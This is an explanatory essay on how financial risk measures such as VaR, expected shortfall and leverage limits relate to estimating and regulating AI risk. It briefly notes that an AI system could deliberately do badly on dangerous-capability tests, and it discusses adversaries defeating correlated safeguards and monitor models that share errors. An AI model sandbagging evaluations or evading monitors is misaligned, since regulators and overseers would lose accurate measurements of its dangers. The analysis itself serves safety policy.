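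Random choice is a weak baseline, because some wrong answers tempt almost everyone. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, allowed for this by using the other models' answers to estimate how tempting each question's wrong answers were. Even after this correction, pairs among the 38 models failed together on the ten benchmarks more often than chance would predict. The excess was about half as large for the pairs whose writing differed most as for those whose writing was most alike, so choosing dissimilar models should help somewhat. But the uncorrected figures are more relevant to a developer who wants a reliable check, because a shared error matters just as much whether it comes from similar training or a misleading question.

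A panel of models gives less protection against error when its members make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026) tested 15 models on exam questions. Their majority vote was right 84.3% of the time, less often than the best single model, at 90.5%. All 15 were wrong on 1.6% of the questions. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on only 0.003% of the questions, even with each model wrong half the time. Models that monitor other models for dangerous behaviour may share more or fewer mistakes than these models did on exams.

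### Value at Risk for a business that uses AI

Perrier (2025), in *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, applies the banks' methods to AI, using an imaginary delivery business with three stages: forecasting demand, picking goods in a warehouse and delivering them. AI does each job better on most days but has a small chance of failing badly. A Gaussian copula links the stages. When AI took over all three, the 95% VaR fell from 42.8 to 30.6, in arbitrary units of cost or time, while expected shortfall rose from 50.5 to 63.1. A manager who looked only at VaR would conclude that AI had made the business safer. Perrier chose the inputs for illustration, so the example shows how VaR can mislead but doesn't measure the actual risk from AI.

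Perrier mentions copulas with tail dependence but does not use one in the simulation. Tail dependence could make VaR even more misleading. Suppose each of the three stages has a 2% chance of a severe failure on any day. If the failures are independent, at least one happens on 5.9% of days, often enough to affect a 95% VaR. If they always coincide, they happen on only 2% of days, too rarely to affect it, although the business now suffers three failures at once. Expected shortfall would reflect the change if the model included the right dependence.

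Perrier also ran a version without a copula, in which the business moves between normal operation, minor failure and major failure. AI raised the VaR from 91 to 167 in this version. The two versions differ in several ways, but even the direction of AI's effect on VaR changes between them.

### When several steps must all go wrong

The estimates so far were too low because they ignored dependence, but *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an essay for a 2022 contest, argues that many estimates of AI catastrophe are too high because they ignore uncertainty. Assuming that someone builds artificial general intelligence, it considers six steps that would all have to happen for an out-of-control AI to disempower humanity permanently. Multiplying the average answers for each step from a survey of 42 people interested in AI risk gave a probability of 18.7%.

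The essay then reports 5,000 simulations, each of which picked one person's answer at random for each step and multiplied the answers together. About half the results were below 3%, and the geometric mean of all the results was 1.6%. They were this low because a single low answer pulls the whole product down, and no high answer can make up for it, since multiplying by even 100% leaves the product unchanged.

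The essay's choice of 1.6% as its best estimate is questionable. If a coin toss decides whether the risk is 20% or 0.2%, the probability of catastrophe is the ordinary average, 10.1%, not the geometric mean, 2%. The ordinary average of the essay's simulations should be close to the original 18.7%. The simulations do show that this average comes largely from a minority of very pessimistic combinations.

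The essay also calls its method "incredibly brittle to correlated parameters". Its simulations combine answers from different people, but someone who is pessimistic about one step may well be pessimistic about the others. Suppose half the respondents are pessimists who give each of the six steps a 95% probability, and half are optimists who give each step 25%. If the simulation draws the answer for each step independently, the average result is 4.7%, the geometric mean is 1.3%, and about two-thirds of the results are below 3%. If each run takes all six answers from one person, half the results are 74% and the other half are 0.02%. The average rises to 37%, while the geometric mean stays at 1.3%.

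With correlation, the typical estimate is therefore still far below the average, and the gap is wider. But a low typical estimate is no longer reassuring, because correlation makes the average risk eight times higher. The SaferAI simulation of hacking partly avoids this problem by drawing all its values from one expert at a time.

### Adversaries

All these calculations treat a common cause as a chance event. A reader commenting on an article in the online magazine Foom about Dung and Mai's work objected that this is the wrong model for powerful AI, because an intelligent adversary could make safeguards fail together even if their failures had never been correlated. In the example of the five safeguards, an attacker who discovers how to cut the power can do it whenever it is useful, so the 1% from past records no longer applies. The bankers who searched for the riskiest securities that would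 still get a top rating did something similar, though they didn't need to break any safeguard.

Studying correlated failures is still useful against such an adversary, although the reader concluded that it is pointless. Five safeguards that depend on the same power supply are easier to defeat than five that have nothing in common, so a defender gains by finding and removing shared weaknesses. The reader's objection is much stronger against estimating the probability that the safeguards will fail together, because past failures can show how often safeguards break down together by accident but not how often someone trying to defeat them will succeed.

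## What happens when a risk estimate becomes a limit

Once VaR limited what traders could do, they had a reason to look for positions whose possible losses it missed. Banks had a similar reason from 1996, because a bank that used its own model had to hold capital of at least three times its average ten-day VaR against its trading positions. Lowering that average by $10 million therefore freed about $30 million for other business.

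### The blow-up strategy

Taleb told the House subcommittee that VaR encourages trades with small, steady gains and a rare, enormous loss. Suppose a trader sells insurance against a market collapse. The contracts earn $40,000 each trading day, or $10 million a year, but about once in ten years the market collapses and they lose $200 million. On average the bank loses $10 million a year. But the chance of a loss on any day is 0.04%, below the 1% threshold, so the one-day 99% VaR is zero and the trade uses none of the trader's limit.

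A bonus of 10% of each year's profit would pay the trader $1 million a year, and the trader would on average collect nine or ten bonuses before the collapse. In Taleb's own illustration, the trader collects 11 and keeps them all, while shareholders and then taxpayers bear the loss. The bank could see the danger from the 99% expected shortfall, which would be about $8 million, but only if it knew how often markets collapse. A bank that estimated the shortfall from a few calm years would again get zero.

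Trades like this do not depend on VaR. One of the blow-ups on Taleb's list came in 1982, about a decade before banks adopted the measure. Yearly bonuses reward such trades whenever the risk measure misses rare losses. VaR made the trades easier to defend because the trader could point to an official figure that showed little risk.

Bookstaber doubted that VaR was central to the crisis. Some banks had left their CDOs out of the VaR calculation because they were off the balance sheet, too new or too hard to model. For many of the securities that did the most damage, regulators set capital by credit rating instead. He blamed the managers, who could see the danger without any model because their unsold holdings had grown from a few billion dollars to thirty or forty billion. If he is right, much of the damage was not due to VaR. But his account supports Taleb's wider complaint, because the ratings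 were also estimates of rare losses that regulators had turned into a capital rule.

### Anchoring and leverage

Some people argued that VaR was harmless to anyone who knew its defects. Taleb replied that a number influences people even when they know it is worthless, an effect psychologists call anchoring. He cited an experiment in which German judges rolled dice before sentencing and gave 50% longer sentences when the dice showed a high number. The experiment is indirect evidence about bankers, and it suggests that the effect depends on the number, so a low VaR would make a bank bolder and a high one would make it more cautious.

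Taleb's larger charge was that VaR increased leverage, the ratio of a firm's assets to its own capital. Managers who believe they have measured the risk of extreme losses are willing to borrow more. He pointed to 28 April 2004, when he said the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) began to replace hard measures such as leverage with models.

A similar story about the 2004 rule is wrong, according to the economist Andrew Lo (2012), who uses it in a review of 21 books on the crisis as an example of how errors spread. In 2008 a former SEC official blamed the rule for letting large securities firms take on much more debt, and several prominent economists repeated the claim. Lo says the rule did not change the limits on leverage. The 12-to-1 limit that critics quoted had not applied to the largest firms. Government auditors also found that three of the four large firms they examined had higher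 leverage at the end of 1998 than at the end of 2006.

Kwak (2012), in *What Did the SEC Really Do in 2004?*, replies that Lo is right only in a narrow sense. Securities firms must keep a minimum of net capital, which they calculate by subtracting from their capital a set percentage of the value of each type of security they hold. The 2004 rule let the largest firms calculate these deductions with their own models, and the SEC expected the deductions to fall by about 40%. If a firm had $10 billion before deductions and $5 billion of deductions, its net capital would rise from $5 billion to $7 billion with no change in what it owned. Its parent company could move the surplus into other businesses. Kwak does not know how much this raised leverage, and thinks it may not have been much.

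Taleb was therefore wrong if he meant that the SEC had lifted a cap on leverage. But the SEC did let firms replace fixed percentages with their own models, and it expected them to need less capital as a result.

### When every bank has the same limit

A VaR limit that protects one bank can endanger others if every bank has one. Suppose a bank holds $100 million of shares and its VaR is exactly at its limit of $1 million. The market becomes more turbulent, the standard deviation of returns rises by a quarter, and VaR rises to $1.25 million. The bank must sell $20 million of shares to get back to the limit. If 50 banks are in the same position, they sell $1 billion at once. Prices fall, the standard deviation rises again, and the banks have to sell more.

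*Endogenous Risk* (Danielsson and Shin, 2002) uses its title term for shocks that people inside a system create or amplify by reacting to it. Its example is the Millennium Bridge in London, which began to sway violently on its opening day in June 2000. When the bridge moved slightly, everyone shifted their weight at the same moment and pushed it further. The chance of a thousand people walking in step looks close to zero if they are assumed to walk at random, because their sideways steps should cancel out. In later tests, the bridge moved only a little with up to 156 people on it, but much more with another ten.

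The stock market crash of 1987 followed a similar pattern. Funds with about $100 billion used formulas that required them to sell shares as prices fell. The market fell by about 10% in the three trading days before the crash. The formulas required $12 billion of sales, but the funds had sold only $4 billion, so they still had $8 billion to sell on Monday morning, the day of the crash.

In *Modelling financial turmoil through endogenous risk*, Danielsson, Shin and Zigrand build a mathematical model of a market in which traders care only about average profit but must obey a VaR limit. The outside shocks never change in size and are independent across assets, yet prices go through calm and turbulent periods, and assets become more correlated in the turbulent ones. In a separate chapter, they add that the same feedback between risk limits and prices can keep measured risk artificially low in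 good times, which encourages dangers to build up. A bank's risk estimate in such a period partly reflects its own and its rivals' confidence.

The theory is persuasive about rules that force people to sell, but there is less evidence that it applies to VaR, since the 1987 crash came before banks adopted it. Bookstaber describes an even earlier case from 1980, when the price of silver collapsed, the Hunt family had to sell cattle to cover its losses, and the two markets began to move together. He also thinks VaR-based capital rules probably made the Asian crisis of 1997 worse.

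Regulators have sometimes lifted a limit to prevent forced sales. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, British regulators suspended a solvency test for life insurers for several weeks. This may have helped the market, but it meant the test did not apply when insurers were under the most strain.

### What regulators changed after 2008

In 2009 the Basel Committee told banks to calculate a second figure, stressed VaR, which applies price changes from a year of severe losses to the current portfolio. This deals with Greenspan's complaint that the models relied on calm years, but if the year used is 2008, the calculation still cannot include a day worse than the worst one that year.

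In 2016 the committee decided to replace VaR with expected shortfall at the 97.5% level, which is the average loss on the worst 2.5% of days. If losses follow a normal curve, this is almost the same as the 99% VaR. Both of the earlier portfolios have a 99% VaR of $1 million, and the one with the normal tail has an expected shortfall of $1.005 million. The other portfolio loses more than $10 million once in 400 years, but its expected shortfall is only about $1.1 million, or 10% more than its VaR, if its power law also holds slightly below VaR.

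In 2024 columns on the site Models and Risk, Danielsson also questioned whether expected shortfall is better than VaR, and reported that risk models are least reliable when markets are in turmoil. He argued that banks in a crisis stop pursuing profits and try to survive, so statistics from normal times are of little use in predicting what they will do.

Regulators also made more use of checks that don't require a probability estimate, such as stress tests and leverage ratios. In a stress test, the regulator chooses the hypothetical crisis. A leverage ratio requires a bank to hold capital equal to a minimum share of its total assets, however safe they appear, and the Basel minimum is 3%.

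The United States has still not completed the change to expected shortfall. After a backlash against a 2023 proposal, regulators issued a new one in March 2026. It would replace VaR with expected shortfall, according to Fox Rothschild's *Federal Reserve and Banking Agencies Announce Sweeping Overhaul of Bank Capital Rules*. Regulators expect the proposal, together with changes to stress tests, to lower capital requirements modestly, according to the law firm Debevoise (2026). Simpson Thacher's *Basel III Endgame Evolution* (2026) explains that banks would use a standard formula by default and could use their own models only with a supervisor's approval, which would depend on how well the models worked for each trading desk. On 1 December 2026 the Federal Reserve was still preparing the final rules, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*.

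The Federal Reserve finished its changes to stress tests on 30 September 2026. It will ask for public comment on its scenarios and models every year and average each bank's results over two years (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). Outsiders will have a better chance of finding errors, but banks will also have more opportunity to prepare for the particular crisis in the test. Averaging makes capital requirements steadier but slower to respond when a bank becomes riskier.

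### Limits that need no probability

Taleb rejects expected shortfall and distrusts stress tests. He wanted regulators to rely on "hard" limits such as leverage, which do not change when someone picks a different model. He also wanted risk models tested like new drugs, with their promoters having to show that the models will harm nobody even if the rare event happens.

Bookstaber also favoured simple measures, but he pointed out that banks can exploit a leverage ratio. The ratio treats $1 million of government bonds like $1 million of risky loans, so a bank at the limit can earn more by exchanging the bonds for the loans. It also doesn't account for reliance on short-term borrowing, which left Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers vulnerable when lenders withdrew. He had more faith than Taleb in stress tests, because crises have much in common, such as falling share prices and higher interest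 rates for riskier borrowers.

A leverage limit can also force a bank to sell assets. Suppose a bank must have capital worth at least 5% of its assets, and has $5 million of capital and $100 million of assets. If the assets lose $1 million in value, its capital falls to $4 million, enough for only $80 million of assets. The bank must then sell $19 million of assets or raise new capital.

A hard limit also rests on a judgement of probability, even if nobody states it. A bank with 3% capital can survive a fall of up to 3% in the value of its assets. A regulator who requires 3% rather than 30% has in effect decided that larger falls are rare enough to accept. The hard limit's advantage is that, unlike a limit based on VaR, it does not loosen automatically after a calm year.

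### A risk threshold for AI

Regulators could also turn an estimate of AI risk into a limit. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by people at SaferAI, outlines one way to do this. Developers would estimate how much harm a system might do, for example in lives or money, and how likely that harm is. Independent experts would audit the estimate, and a regulator would compare it with a tolerance threshold before deciding whether to allow the system's release. The paper leaves the level of the threshold to policymakers.

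The company that gains from a low estimate would produce the estimate itself, as under the SEC's 2004 rule. An audit should help, but the auditor would not have the daily results that a bank supervisor can use to check an estimate.

Touzet and colleagues want proof that the gravest harms cannot happen, and do not think a low probability is enough. They looked at nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines, and found that each combines probability estimates with requirements that a system must meet whatever the estimates are. The US Navy's submarine safety programme does not accept probability estimates as grounds for certification, because nobody can verify them.

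They concede that AI developers cannot yet supply such proof. Nobody can list all the ways a general-purpose system might fail or directly test for a catastrophic loss of control, and the system may find ways around its safety rules. They therefore call for research into provably safe AI. In the meantime, a regulator who insisted on proof would have to block such systems or settle for weaker evidence.

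Proof in other industries is also less than absolute. Nuclear engineers must show that a reactor would survive a major coolant leak combined with the worst single failure of a safety system. The choice of one failure rather than two is a judgement about what is likely. Engineers using this type of analysis had struggled to predict an accident like Three Mile Island, in which several failures combined.

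The European Union's Code of Practice already calls on developers of the most advanced models to carry out both risk modelling and risk estimation. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, note that the Code calls for "state of the art" methods without defining them, and that experts disagree about which methods qualify.

Touzet and colleagues found that published estimates, including those from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, mostly measured what models can do. A high score on hacking tasks shows that a model could be dangerous, but not how many attacks to expect or how much damage they would do. Researchers and developers have also worked on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe, but these are not designed to estimate the likelihood and severity of harm either. A regulator could not directly compare either kind of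 evidence with a tolerance for deaths or financial losses.

### Building and checking the models

Jackson and colleagues, who drew on a workshop with 22 experts, acknowledge that a model of catastrophe is hard to check because its purpose is to help prevent the events that would test it. They suggest checking parts of it instead. For example, researchers can give novice hackers access to an AI system, measure how much better they do, and compare the result with what the risk model assumed. Researchers can also vary each input to see whether the conclusion changes. This shows which guesses matter most, but a model can pass the test and still be wrong.

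The workshop participants also wanted a record of every assumption, the evidence for it and how confident the modellers were. Reviews would take place when a much more capable AI system or a new type of attack appeared, as well as on a schedule. Some participants thought that developers should build at least the basic models and that outside evaluators should challenge those models using independent information. The paper adds that no organisation should both advise a developer on a model and audit that model.

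A more serious problem for a threshold is that risk models cover only some of the possible scenarios. Workshop participants warned that many models may therefore give only a lower bound on the total risk. SaferAI's hacking study, for instance, modelled nine of 560 combinations, so the risk from all 560 could be above the threshold even if the total for those nine is below it. Banks made a similar error when they left CDOs out of VaR.

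Unlike a mortgage security, an AI system could also distort the measurements by deliberately doing badly on a test of dangerous abilities. Touzet and colleagues warn that risk models could become less useful if systems do this routinely.

### Alternatives to a single threshold

Developers could report a range rather than one figure, which would make the estimate look less precise than VaR did. A regulator with a 1% threshold would still have to decide what to do about a range from 0.01% to 5%. Wide probability bands, such as those Wisakanto and colleagues use, are also hard to mistake for exact measurements, but a safeguard that halves the risk may leave it in the same band, and the developer would then get no credit for adding it.

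Another possibility is to use the models to compare safeguards rather than to decide whether a system is safe enough. Jackson and colleagues point out that two models can give very different estimates of yearly damage and still show the same safeguard reducing it most. The estimates can be less accurate for this purpose, but the comparison does not settle whether a regulator should allow a release.

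*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) addresses the tendency to expect only the kinds of disaster that have already happened. It proposes that one team write detailed accounts of possible catastrophes and that insurance underwriters then estimate the probability and cost of each. The US government already asks insurers to do something similar for terrorism. In one scenario, a car bomb spreads radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta, and insurers must estimate their losses from property damage, interrupted business and injured workers.

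Their mathematical model is a standard one from insurance. The total loss up to time t is

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

where N(t) is the number of catastrophes so far and each Z is the loss from one of them. An analyst who relies only on past events leaves out every kind of catastrophe that has not happened yet. Writing new scenarios brings some of them into the calculation.

Carpenter and colleagues argue for keeping the two teams independent. A team that did both jobs might leave out scenarios it considered unlikely, or give too much weight to those it had worked hardest on. But the process is slow and expensive, and the underwriters' probabilities would still be guesses. A vivid account can also make an event seem more likely, even though each added detail makes the exact sequence it describes less likely.

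Absolute limits on AI would not require a precise risk estimate. Jackson and colleagues mention the bans on chemical and biological weapons as models for such limits. A ban on a particular use of AI would not loosen after several years without an accident. But it would also rule out safe and valuable applications, and someone would still have to judge which dangers justify a ban.

Taleb also wanted a financial system that could absorb large shocks and errors in its models, with less debt, more spare capacity and no bank too big to fail. For AI, this might mean backup systems for electricity and water, or spare hospital capacity in case someone uses AI to cause an epidemic. Such preparations could help with disasters nobody had predicted, but they cost money even in years when nothing goes wrong. They would do little against extinction or a permanent loss of human control, because people could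 not recover from either.
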